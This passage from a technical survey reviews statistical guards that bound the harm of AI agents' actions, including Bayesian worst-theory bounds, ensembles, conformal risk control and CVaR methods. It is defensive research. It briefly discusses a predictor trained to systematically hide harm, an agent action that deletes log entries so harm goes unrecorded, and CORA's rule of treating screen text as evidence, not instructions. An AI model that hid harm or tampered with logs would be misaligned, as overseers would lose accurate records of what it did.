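| 96% on 0.1%, 4% on 60% | 2.5%, reject | 0.1%, accept | 60%, reject |
| 90% on 0.1%, and ten theories with 1% each on 5% | 0.59%, accept | 5%, reject | 0.1%, accept |
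| 99% on 0.1%, 1% on 60% | 0.70%, accept | 0.1%, accept | 0.1%, accept |

An upper bound on the harm rate can be less cautious than the mean. The bound is a VaR of the posterior, so it stays at 0.1% despite a 4% chance that the harm rate is 60%. CVaR instead averages the harm rate over the worst 5% of the posterior, which leads to rejection in all four cases.

A different problem with the worst-theory rule is that it depends on how the engineers divide up the possibilities. The first and third rows describe the same beliefs about the harm rate, but the third row splits the high-risk theory into ten versions that differ in an irrelevant detail, and each version falls below the cutoff.

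All three rules also depend on the prior, which is how plausible each theory was before the data came in. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) applies worst-case reasoning to the prior. It takes every prior consistent with what the assessors are willing to assert, updates each one on the software's record, and uses the lowest resulting probability that the software will handle its next m demands without failing. Suppose the assessors of the web service have no data yet and agree only that the high-risk theory has a probability between 5% and 20%. The mean harm rate is then between 0.35% and 1.08%, and the cautious answer, 1.08%, is over budget. The worst-case prior differs between questions, so assessors cannot use a single cautious prior for all of them.

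### The Bayesian oracle's set of plausible theories

Bengio and colleagues motivate the worst-theory rule with the example of a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is right. The highest risk estimate among the members is therefore at least as high as the true risk. But some members are much less credible than others, so the committee needs a rule for whose estimates to consider.

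Their simpler proposal, which picks the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm, assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed process. An agent's data are not like that, because what it sees depends on what it did earlier. For dependent data they use a set of plausible theories:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least κ times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
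3. Use the highest harm probability among the theories that remain.

The cutoff κ lies between 0 and 1. In the web-service example, the high-risk theory stays in the set if κ is at most 10%.

Let γ now be the certificate failure probability, the chance that the procedure gives a bound that is too low. By the theorem, if κ is less than γ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − γ the bound is at least the true harm probability for every action at every time.

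The proof uses the number 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. When the data come from the true theory, this number doesn't rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that gives investors no expected profit. The chance that such a price ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20, since otherwise an investor could expect to make money by buying and waiting for it to do so. So with γ at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior of the true theory never falls below a twentieth of its prior. When this holds and κ is lower than a twentieth of the prior, the true theory always stays in the set, so the maximum over the set is at least the true harm probability.

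This result is strong because it requires only that the posterior not rule out the truth, even if it never converges to it. The result also holds when the data come from an agent whose behaviour keeps changing.

The drawback is that κ must be very small. If the true theory had a prior of one in a thousand and γ is 5%, κ must be below one in 20,000, and any theory with more than that share of the posterior can block an action. Realistic theories of the world would have far smaller priors. If the prior halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down, a 100-bit theory starts at about 10⁻³⁰, and κ has to be smaller still. Adapting the product rule to dependent data is no better, because the bound then has to be divided by γ times the prior. For the web service, with the same prior of one in a thousand, this gives an upper bound of 10,000% on the harm probability, which is uninformative.

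### If the true theory is missing

The theorem also requires the true theory to have some prior weight. Bengio and colleagues use a coin to illustrate what can happen otherwise. Suppose the coin is fair, but the only theories considered are that heads has a probability of 70% or of 30%, each with a prior of 50%. Each head multiplies the odds of the 70% theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of about 100 heads or tails is typical, which gives odds of roughly 10³⁷ to one in favour of one of the wrong theories. With more tosses, the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

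If heads stood for harm, the guard would sometimes be almost sure the risk was 30% when it was really 50%. The set of plausible theories wouldn't help, because at those odds it would contain only the 30% theory for any realistic κ.

With independent data, the posterior concentrates on whichever theories are closest to the truth overall, but such a theory can predict ordinary events very well and still be wrong about the rare actions that cause harm. One open problem that Bengio and colleagues list is to find bounds that need only partial explanations, so that no single theory has to model everything correctly.

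### The exploding-bandit experiment

They also tested the guards on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten binary features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. The agent starts with equal belief in each of the 1,024 possible lists. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is close to the best arm's expected reward, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

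The guard rejects any arm whose estimated chance of explosion is above a limit, and the episode ends if it rejects all ten arms. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each version of the guard.

With κ close to 0, the guard blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With κ close to 1, it rarely rejected an arm, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guard that used the posterior mean, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The product rule was about as restrictive as the guard with a very small κ.

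The theorem only applies when κ is small enough to make the guard restrictive. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires κ below about one in 20,000, and above 1/1,024 there is no guarantee. With κ this small, all 1,024 lists still count as plausible at the start of an episode, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward. Under that list, every arm is as explosive as its features allow. If the guard rejects every arm, it never collects the evidence that would rule that list out.

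Large cutoffs usually gave underestimates for arms with a true explosion probability of 50%, where errors mattered most. Across all arms, they gave overestimates more often than the theorem guaranteed, but those came from the less dangerous arms. Counting how often a bound holds can therefore make a guard look safer than it is.

The posterior mean did decently here, but this is weak evidence for using it elsewhere. Each episode used a new hidden list drawn from exactly the agent's prior, so errors were independent across episodes, which is the case where averaging works. A fairer test of shared error would keep one hidden list for all 10,000 episodes, without letting the agent learn between episodes, and repeat this for many lists.

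An agent that would otherwise be unable to act can hand control to a trusted mentor. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) does this when its own uncertainty makes optimisation risky. The paper proves that the agent's optimising policy won't trigger any given simple event until a mentor has triggered it first. The proof uses a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable theory. This solves the missing-theory problem in principle, but nobody can compute such a prior, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

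### Harm that nobody records

Data can also fail to distinguish between two theories that differ in an important way. Suppose that under one theory the harm label is 1 when harm has occurred, and under the other it is 1 when the log shows that harm has occurred. As long as the log is accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data is collected.

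If logging ever fails, the labels will match the theory about the log rather than the theory about actual harm. That evidence wrongly makes the theory about actual harm less plausible, perhaps much less.

The worst-theory rule can block a first attempt to tamper with the log that a rule using the mean might allow, provided that tampering counts as harm under the theory about actual harm. With a small enough κ, both theories very probably stay in the set until the first logging failure. Suppose the theory about actual harm has a posterior of 10%, and the risk of an action that deletes log entries is 5% under that theory and zero under the theory about the log. The mean risk is 0.5%, so the action passes a 1% budget. Neither rule offers much protection once tampering has succeeded.

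### Later guardrails from the same group

The same line of research led to Scientist AI, a proposed system that predicts events but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a guard that blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. The paper adds that the guard should also reject questions whose premise is extremely unlikely, because the probability of harm given a premise is undefined if the premise has a probability of zero.

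*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the guard in more detail. The guard withholds an answer if releasing it, compared with withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. Unlike a budget, this limit is relative. A threshold of 0.69 lets the odds of harm nearly double, whether that raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 10% to 18%. The guard also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice.

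The predictor approximates a single posterior probability, which already averages over theories. The 2026 guard therefore follows the posterior-mean rule, with a conservative threshold to cover approximation error, rather than the worst-theory rule from the earlier paper. This makes the guard much easier to compute but brings back the shared-error problem. The 2026 paper separately assumes that a guard using the exact posterior would keep a deployment's total risk acceptably low, which does not follow from the limit on each answer.

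The paper's main theorem bounds the probability of a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. The bound is the product of two factors. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with similar training loss. The second is the most that training can multiply that share. If the factors were one in a million and 1,000, the bound would be 0.1%. The paper argues from the design, rather than from measurements of a trained network, that both factors should be small, because hiding harm takes many coordinated errors and the training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

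The theorem also defines danger by the posterior probability of harm, not the true rate. If the true rate is 5% and the posterior mean is 0.59%, a predictor that outputs 0.59% counts as correct. The guarantee explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. So even if its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't show that the posterior is accurate, and an operator with a harm budget would need separate evidence for that.

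### Ensembles and RACER

Engineers commonly use an ensemble instead of a posterior and treat each network as a theory. This is a crude substitute, because a small ensemble can easily miss a high-risk theory. If five networks were drawn independently from the posterior in the web-service example, there would be a 59% chance that none of them represented the high-risk theory. It would take 29 networks to get that chance below 5%. Real ensembles are probably worse, because their members are not independent.

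*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) uses an ensemble of networks to teach a small off-road car to drive fast without crashing too often. Each network is a critic that predicts a distribution of future reward, which represents randomness in the outcome. Disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty. The algorithm mixes the predicted distributions into one and trains the car to do well in the worst fraction of outcomes in that mixture.

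Combining the critics' predictions into a mixture before computing CVaR can give a different result from averaging their separate CVaRs. Suppose a crash is a loss of 1, and one critic out of five puts its probability at 50% while the other four put it at zero. The mixture has a 10% chance of a crash, so its 10% CVaR is 1. Averaging the critics' CVaRs would give only 0.2. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the mixture is always at least as pessimistic as the average, and that the difference can be large only if the critics disagree about the tail.

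For added caution, the critics also learn to make more uncertain predictions for actions beyond the current limits, and the car starts with a low speed limit that rises only as the CVaR improves.

In simulation on flat ground, the car rolled over an average of 69 times during 250,000 training steps with the full method, 122 times without the epistemic part, and 287 times with a standard algorithm that maximises average reward. On bumpy ground the figures were 100, 165 and 363. Despite its caution during training, the full method also ended up faster than the standard algorithm, at 6.8 metres per second compared with 5.9 on flat ground. A real car, one tenth of full size, failed twice during training, compared with four times for the standard algorithm, but these counts are too small to show much on their own.

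One simulated rollover shows that an ensemble can help detect danger but may offer little protection. Shortly before the car tipped over, the average predicted reward was still high, but the CVaR had dropped sharply. This warning did not prevent the rollover, and it came from only one member of the ensemble. Without that member, the ensemble would have confidently made the wrong prediction.

The method doesn't check the confidence estimate directly. The crash counts are good evidence that the extra caution helps, but they don't establish that the predicted crash probabilities are calibrated. Stachowicz and Levine don't claim calibration, and they say they aim to reduce failures rather than provide a true safety constraint.

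### D-ATACOM and feedback from observed costs

The D-ATACOM method does include an outside check. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to predict how much a robot will violate its constraints from a given state onward. The network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian, from which the algorithm computes a CVaR. A controller that uses a model of the robot's mechanics then adjusts each action to keep this CVaR below a threshold.

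After every episode, the algorithm lowers the threshold if the observed cost was over budget and raises it if the cost was under budget. An overconfident network therefore gets a stricter threshold once its mistakes start to cause violations.

This is better than no check, but it adjusts a single threshold for all states. If the predictions are too high in the middle of a room and too low near the door, no single threshold is right for both. The correction also works badly for rare disasters, because the algorithm keeps loosening the limit during a long run without harm. Storing past failures in a separate memory partly compensates, because safe experience then can't push them out of the training data.

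The Gaussian's spread is also a doubtful measure of uncertainty caused by a lack of data. Günster and colleagues present it as a way to estimate total uncertainty, but the network learns it from variation in predicted future costs, so the spread need not be wide in a state the robot has never visited. In simulated air hockey, the learned constraint was poor near the corners of the table, where the policy performed less well.

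Across three simulated tasks with 25 training runs each, the method was generally safer during training than the alternatives. It did best when a robot had to steer around another moving robot, where it was the only method that learned to actively avoid collisions. In air hockey it was safer but learned more slowly and ended with a lower score. The robot has to enter unsafe states to learn the constraint, so Günster and colleagues still consider it difficult to train directly on real robots.

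### The calibrated-model assumption in SOOPER

Some recent methods provably keep an agent safe while it learns, if its uncertainty estimate is correct. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an algorithm called SOOPER. The agent starts with a cautious policy that is already safe and tries to improve on it. It also learns a model of how the world responds to its actions, with a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for every state and action. The plausible models are those within βσ of μ.

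Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the agent switches to the cautious policy instead. Searching for the worst plausible model is intractable, so the algorithm computes the pessimistic estimate by adding a penalty of λσ to the cost of each step. If λ is large enough, this estimate is higher than the worst plausible model's and therefore still safe.

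The proof requires λ to be very large. One of the factors in λ is the discount divided by 1 minus the discount, which is 99 for a discount of 0.99. In the experiments, the engineer chooses λ. On a task where a cart swings up a pole, larger values kept the cost within budget more reliably but allowed less reward.

The theorem holds if the model is well calibrated, which here means that, with high probability, the true dynamics lie within the plausible range for every state and action. This condition is much stronger than calibration of a harm score, which only has to be right on average. In practice, σ is the standard deviation across an ensemble of neural networks, and no theorem shows that an ensemble meets the condition.

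SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks in the main comparison. It did the same in five training runs on a real remote-controlled race car, where it roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy. It also coped with random disturbances to its actions that violated the assumptions of the proof. However, the limit applies to average cost, so staying within it doesn't rule out a few episodes with very high cost.

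It is also hard to tell how much of this safety comes from the uncertainty estimate. Wendl and colleagues say the agent was robust to disturbances partly because its cautious policy was already conservative enough. A good fallback can protect the agent even when σ is wrong, provided the agent switches to it in time.

An engineer can test part of the calibration assumption by counting how often observed outcomes fall outside the predicted range, after allowing for noise. If 1,000 independent checks find no misses, the miss rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to states like those the agent visited, and an agent that explores cautiously will have visited few dangerous states.

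## Setting the threshold from labelled outcomes

An operator who doesn't trust a guard's scores as probabilities can still use them to rank actions, then set the threshold using labelled outcomes. People label a sample of the agent's proposed actions as harmful or harmless, and the operator picks the highest threshold that keeps accepted harm in the sample low enough. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, gives an exact rule for how low that harm must be. Its guarantee holds for any predictor, however badly calibrated, as long as the labelled cases are exchangeable with the new ones.

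The sample has to include actions that the guard would reject, so someone must run those actions in a sandbox or judge what they would have done.

### Exchangeability and split conformal prediction

*NL2RCtrl* (2026), a paper on building controllers from written requirements, defines cases as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when they are put in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are too, even though each card affects which ones can follow. Actions from before and after a software update usually aren't exchangeable, and neither are successive steps of one run, where a mistake at step 3 can make harm at step 4 more likely.

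If 99 labelled cases and one new case are exchangeable, the new case is no more likely than any other to have the highest cost, so the chance that its cost exceeds all the others is at most 1%, whatever the distribution of costs.

Split conformal prediction uses this fact to set the margin for a severity predictor. The engineer keeps n labelled cases out of training and computes the error C − Ĉ for each, where C is the true cost and Ĉ is the predicted cost. The engineer then sorts the errors from lowest to highest and sets the margin m to the error in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The cost of a new case exceeds Ĉ + m with probability at most δ. *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds a planning method on this result.

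With 199 cases and a 5% budget, the margin is the 190th smallest error. If that error is 6 and the harm limit is 20, an action with a predicted harm of 12 passes, because 12 + 6 is below 20. At most 5% of all proposed actions will both pass this check and exceed the limit. This guarantee covers ordinary proposals but can fail for actions that an optimiser chose because their predicted harm was low, so Zhao and colleagues certify each solution on fresh data.

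### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the idea to the average of any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For a guard with threshold τ, the loss is 1 if the guard accepts an action and the action is harmful, and 0 otherwise. The operator picks the highest τ for which

(harmful accepted cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ.

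The probability that the next proposed action is both accepted and harmful is then at most δ. With 1,000 labels and δ = 1%, the guard may accept up to nine harmful cases in the sample.

The added 1 accounts for the new action, whose label is unknown. Suppose an operator knew that label and chose the highest threshold at which harmful accepted cases made up at most a share δ of all n + 1 cases. That threshold wouldn't depend on the order of the cases. By exchangeability, the new case would be equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of being both harmful and accepted would be at most δ. The actual rule counts the new case as harmful and accepted, so its threshold is never higher than the operator's, and lowering the threshold cannot increase the chance of accepting a harmful case.

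Feng and colleagues give a shorter proof for CORA, their guard for phone agents. The proof applies exchangeability directly to the real threshold, which isn't quite valid because that threshold depends on the labelled cases but not on the new one. Their result still holds, because the longer argument covers it.

The proof fails if a stricter setting can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the average loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. The rule therefore can't be applied directly to the share of accepted actions that are harmful, because a higher threshold may let in many harmless actions and lower that share. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that many losses have no adjustable threshold, and instead gives the policy an adjustable setting that controls its distribution of actions.

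For graded harm, the same rule enforces a chance constraint if the operator counts a case as harmful whenever its cost exceeds t.

The standard method can also leave part of the budget unused. With a 0.1% budget, it does not allow the guard to accept any harmful cases in a sample of either 999 or 1,500, although the larger sample lowers the average rate of accepted harm to 0.067%. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes a procedure that uses some of this unused budget.

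### Average and high-confidence guarantees

The rule implies a minimum number of labels. Even if the guard accepts no harmful case, 1/(n + 1) must be at most δ, so a 1% budget requires at least 99 labels and a 0.1% budget at least 999. With fewer labels, the guard has to reject everything.

This guarantees the budget only on average, over both new actions and possible calibration samples. Suppose many operators each draw 999 independent cases and choose the highest threshold that accepts no harmful one. If harm is common enough for the threshold to matter, their guards will accept harmful actions at an average rate of 0.1%. But about 37% of the operators will have a guard that exceeds the budget, and 5% will have one that exceeds three times the budget.

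A high-confidence guarantee instead limits the certificate failure probability γ, the chance that the sample leads the operator to a threshold whose true rate is over budget. If the guard accepts no harmful case among n, the requirement is

(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ γ.

Showing with 95% confidence that the guard meets a 0.1% budget takes 2,995 labels if it accepts no harmful cases among them. If it accepts some, the operator can use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true rate still compatible with the count at that confidence level.

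This guarantee still holds when the operator chooses the threshold from the same labels, provided they start with the strictest threshold, loosen it gradually and stop before the first one that fails the test. The chosen threshold can have a true rate above δ only if the first threshold whose true rate exceeds δ passes the test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The choice of bound also matters. Zhao and colleagues give a simple formula for high-confidence guarantees that adds √(ln(1/γ)/2n) to the required quantile level. They note that Clopper–Pearson bounds are less conservative but take more computation. The two bounds differ greatly when harm is rare, as the table shows for the case where the guard accepts no harm in the sample.

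| Harm budget | Labels for an average guarantee | Labels for 95% confidence, exact | Labels for 95% confidence, simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 640 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 15,200 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| One in a million | 999,999 | 3.0 million | 1.5 trillion |

The last row is the per-action limit from the running example of an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day. Nobody is likely to label three million actions for one guard, so labels alone can't certify such a limit.

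Under an average guarantee, extra labels reduce how far a guard goes over budget, but they don't make going over much less likely. With 10,000 labels and a 1% budget, the average rule allows 99 harmful accepted cases, while the high-confidence rule allows 83. Under the average rule, the true rate exceeds 1% about half the time, but exceeds 1.2% only about 3% of the time.

An unlucky calibration sample affects all of a guard's later actions, as other shared errors do. The average guarantee is therefore more useful to a company with hundreds of separately calibrated guards than to an operator with only one.

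### CORA and the harm rate it limits

CORA sets its cut-off with the average rule, which limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. Feng and colleagues write that a budget of 1% ensures that, on average, at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but that share can be higher. If an agent proposes 10,000 actions and the guard accepts 2,000, of which 100 are harmful, the harmful actions are 1% of those proposed but 5% of those executed.

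Under the same measure, an agent whose proposals are harmful 0.8% of the time needs no guard to meet a 1% budget.

Feng and colleagues tested the parts of their system on 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% budget. The rule chose a threshold of 0.952, at which the agent carried out 89.95% of steps, and harmful executed steps were 2.42% of the total. Fixed thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 all led to less harm and fewer executed steps. A fixed threshold of 0.952 would have matched the calibrated one exactly, contrary to their conclusion that no fixed threshold does. The benefit of calibration is that it finds such a threshold from data and provides a guarantee.

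Calibration can also compensate for a worse score. CORA normally keeps the user's original goal fixed and treats text on the screen as evidence, never as instructions. Without this protection, the calibration rule lowered the threshold to 0.378, which kept harm within the budget at 4.19%.

Harm exceeded the budget in another of their tests, which concerned the Diagnostician, the second model that decides what happens to rejected actions. At the same threshold of 0.952, the agent carried out 93.3% of steps and harm rose to 5.67%. If the two tests are comparable, nearly all the extra executed steps were harmful. The conformal guarantee covers only the actions that the guard accepts, so a system that can revive rejected actions also needs to count the harm from those it revives.

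The main comparison used 150 harmful tasks that people wrote for a new benchmark. It tested CORA against AutoGLM, the phone agent CORA builds on, running without a gate. The rule limits harmful executed steps as a share of all steps. That share was slightly worse with CORA, at 4.37% against 3.58% for AutoGLM alone, though both rates are below the 5% budget from the component tests. Harmful steps made up 5.34% of executed steps with CORA and 6.42% with AutoGLM alone.

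CORA's reported goal achievement was higher, at 79.8% compared with 44.4%. The appendix defines goal achievement as the share of steps that the agent carries out, so the higher figure isn't evidence that the agent finished more tasks. On 20 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, the number completed rose from six to eight, which is encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

The cause of these differences is unclear. A gate that only blocks actions can't raise the share carried out, so some of the change must come from the Diagnostician or from the agents taking different paths through the tasks. Blocking alone also can't explain the 24.37% harm rate of AutoGLM with a keyword filter.

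The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to these results. Feng and colleagues deliberately kept the benchmark separate from the training and calibration data, so its cases aren't exchangeable with the calibration cases. They suggest reweighting the calibration data to partly correct for such differences.

Steps from one episode are also related, so Feng and colleagues put whole episodes into either the calibration set or the test set. This prevents leakage between the two sets but doesn't make the steps within an episode exchangeable. An operator could treat each episode as a single case, but would then need at least 999 labelled episodes, instead of 999 labelled actions, for a 0.1% budget.

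### Conformal control of CVaR

Angelopoulos and colleagues left it open whether their kind of average guarantee could extend to CVaR. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a high-confidence method instead. It limits the CVaR of human harm ratings by filtering a language model's responses with an automatic harm score:

1. For each of n prompts, the language model writes a set of candidate responses. People rate the harm of each one, and the harm predictor scores it.
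2. For each possible cutoff, the algorithm keeps the responses that score below it and records the worst human rating among them. If none remain, the system declines to answer and the recorded harm is zero.
3. The algorithm sorts the n recorded values and averages the highest share α. This is the order-statistic estimate of CVaR.
4. It adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound.
5. It chooses the highest cutoff for which this upper bound is within the limit, both there and at every lower cutoff.

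For 95% confidence, the margin is 1.645σ/√n. To compute σ, the algorithm raises every value below the estimated VaR to the VaR, takes the standard deviation of the result and divides it by the tail share α. With 6,000 prompts and a 10% tail share, the estimate is the average of the 600 worst values. If the standard deviation is 0.08 before dividing by α, the margin is 0.017.

The guarantee holds however the human ratings and the automatic scores disagree. The harm recorded at each cutoff is the worst rating among the remaining responses, so loosening the cutoff never lowers it, and the system can return any of those responses.

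Disagreement instead increases the computation needed to run the system. Chen and colleagues suggest generating responses to a new prompt until one scores below the cutoff. If each response passes with probability a, this takes 1/a attempts on average. Suppose that for half of all prompts every response passes, and for the other half only 1% of responses pass. The average is then 50.5 attempts per prompt, even though about half of first attempts pass.

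Resampling needs to stop after the same number of candidates as in calibration. During calibration, a prompt with no acceptable candidate counts as a refusal with zero harm. Unlimited resampling would eventually produce an answer to such a prompt, and the calibration data don't measure how harmful that answer would be.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts with 40 responses each from Llama 2 7B. They used 60% of the prompts to choose the cutoff and 40% to test it. Detoxify, a model that scores toxicity, rated the responses in place of people, and versions of it retrained on biased data served as the harm predictor. The rank correlation between the retrained versions' scores and Detoxify's ranged from 0.57 to 0.78.

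The method kept CVaR within the limit for tail shares of 50%, 25% and 10%, and it needed fewer resampling attempts as the two scores agreed more closely. This is good evidence that the statistics work at those tail shares. It doesn't show how closely an automatic score would follow real human judgements, or how many attempts resampling would then need. The results are also averages over 15 random splits, which are too few to check a 95% confidence level. Even with a true failure rate of 15%, 15 independent trials would have a 9% chance of producing no failures.

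### Asymptotic and finite-sample bounds

The 95% confidence in this method is asymptotic: it becomes accurate as the number of prompts grows, but it isn't guaranteed for any particular number. The risk of error is greatest when severe harm is rare. Suppose 0.1% of prompts lead to the highest possible rating of 1 and the rest lead to ratings near zero. The true 1% CVaR is about 0.1. But a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no severe case, and then both the estimate and its margin are close to zero.

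Chen and colleagues compared their method with two that hold for any sample size. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution can be from the true one at any point. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, this limit is 1.75 percentage points. To get an upper bound, the method therefore assigns the highest possible rating to the worst 1.75% of cases. The resulting bound is cautious for a 10% tail share and useless for a 1% share, where it equals the highest possible rating until there are about 18,400 prompts.

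The other method, based on Berk–Jones statistics, is tighter at the extremes but takes much more computation. In the experiment, both methods kept CVaR within the limit, but they set stricter cutoffs and needed more resampling. The asymptotic method is a reasonable choice when the tail share is modest and there are thousands of labels, but for rare disasters a finite-sample bound is worth the stricter cutoffs and extra resampling.

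Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, found a way to give CVaR an average guarantee with a finite sample. They start from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For any fixed trial threshold s, the average of s + max(C − s, 0)/α is at least the CVaR. This average is an ordinary expected loss, so conformal risk control can limit it. If B is the largest possible cost, the rule is

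[ Σ (s + max(Cᵢ − s, 0)/α) + s + max(B − s, 0)/α ] / (n + 1) ≤ limit,

where the sum runs over the n labelled costs Cᵢ. The operator has to choose s from separate data, because the guarantee assumes that s doesn't depend on the calibration cases.

For binary harm, this agrees with the simpler rule. With s = 0, a 5% tail share and a CVaR limit of 0.2, the new case contributes 20/(n + 1), which is within the limit when there are at least 99 labels. The equivalent chance constraint has a 1% budget and also requires at least 99 labels.

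Yeh and colleagues' bound is certain only for an average over calibration samples, so a particular sample can still produce a threshold that breaks the limit. They describe the bound as certain in contrast to high-probability bounds.

They also take the threshold into account when training the predictor. The algorithm splits each batch of training data in half, calibrates a threshold on one half and measures performance on the other. It then adjusts the network, allowing for how the network's weights affect the threshold. After training, the operator calibrates the threshold again on fresh data.

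In a test on colon images, a model had to find growths while missing only a limited share of their pixels. Calibrating an existing model to miss at most 1% led it to flag up to 80% of healthy pixels. Training that took the threshold into account reduced these false alarms by 23–42% on average across three limits, and the miss rates stayed within those limits. In a simulated battery-trading problem with a CVaR limit on losses, the same kind of training raised average profit by 7.2–22.6% compared with calibration alone.

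The battery experiment also depends on a weak assumption about the largest possible loss, which the rule requires. Yeh and colleagues set it to 100 at full trading volume because no loss in their training and validation data was larger. If a price spike caused a loss of 1,000, the guarantee would no longer hold.

*Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026) applies conformal methods to spectral risk measures, which include CVaR and can give extra weight to the very worst outcomes.

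### Why CVaR needs a limit on costs

Bounding CVaR from a sample requires some assumption about costs that the sample doesn't contain. Three thousand harmless cases are compatible with a harm rate of 0.1%, and at that rate an unseen harm of one million units would add 20,000 to the 5% CVaR. A chance constraint avoids this problem because it depends only on how often the cost exceeds t.

The largest possible cost also determines how many labels Yeh and colleagues' rule needs. With a CVaR limit of 20, a tail share of 5% and s at 0, a largest cost of 1,000 requires at least 999 labels, and a largest cost of one million requires at least 999,999. An operator can reduce the number of labels needed by capping the damage itself, for example with a spending limit on the agent's account.

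A hard cap isn't the only option. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, prove error bounds for costs that have no maximum but whose tails are thin enough. If the tail falls off at least exponentially, the probability that the estimate is wrong by more than a small amount ε is at most a constant times

exp(−k·n·α²·ε²),

where k depends on the distribution. For the same error and confidence, this bound requires 25 times as many samples at a 1% tail share as at 5%. The actual error often grows more slowly than that.

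For heavier tails, Prashanth and colleagues assume only that the average of |C|ᵖ is below a known value for some p between 1 and 2. Their estimator leaves out costs above a cap that rises as more samples arrive, so one very large early cost can't dominate the result. The number of samples needed grows as (1/αε) to the power p/(p − 1). Halving the error takes four times as many samples if p is 2, eight times if p is 1.5, and about 2,000 times if p is 1.1.

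These results show how the difficulty grows, but an operator can't use them to calculate how many labels to collect. The constant k depends on the unknown distribution, including how many costs lie near the VaR. The bound on |C|ᵖ is also an assumption about the same rare costs that may be missing from the sample.

### A threshold that changes during planning

*ConstrainedZero* also uses a conformal method to adjust a threshold, but without labelled outcomes at that stage. The planner searches through possible sequences of actions, and a neural network estimates the probability that each will end in failure. The search starts with a threshold equal to the target failure probability δ. Each time it updates the estimate for an action, it also changes the threshold:

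new threshold = old threshold + η(e − δ),

where η is a small step size and e is 1 if the estimated failure probability is above the current threshold and 0 otherwise.

The update comes from adaptive conformal inference, which normally compares predictions with observed outcomes and becomes more cautious after a miss. Here the update uses the planner's own estimates instead of outcomes, and it loosens the threshold when an action looks too dangerous, to avoid rejecting every action. If the updates settle down, about a fraction δ of the explored estimates will lie above the threshold, but this doesn't limit the true failure rate.

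The planner also keeps the adjusted threshold between the lowest and highest failure estimates among the available actions, so at least one action always passes. When it selects an action, it uses the higher of the adjusted threshold and the original target, so the adaptation can relax the target but never tighten it.

The experiments covered three simulated problems with 100 runs each.

| Problem | Target failure rate | With adaptation | With a fixed threshold |
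|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a location from noisy readings | 1% | 1% | 66% |
| Avoiding an aircraft collision | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Storing carbon dioxide underground | 5% | 5% | 69% |

The rule greatly reduces failures even though it can only loosen the threshold. The paper's explanation is that a planner with a fixed constraint doesn't take the results of its actions into account. Another likely reason is that the planner multiplies an action's value by zero if the action fails the check. If every action in a state looks too dangerous, then with a fixed threshold they all tie at zero and the planner chooses arbitrarily. With adaptation, the least dangerous action still passes.

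According to the paper, approximate estimates can make the true failure rate differ from the target, even though adaptive conformal inference has a convergence guarantee. The experiments don't rule out such a difference. At 95% confidence, one failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 4.7%, and five failures are compatible with a rate as high as about 10%.

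## Distribution shift

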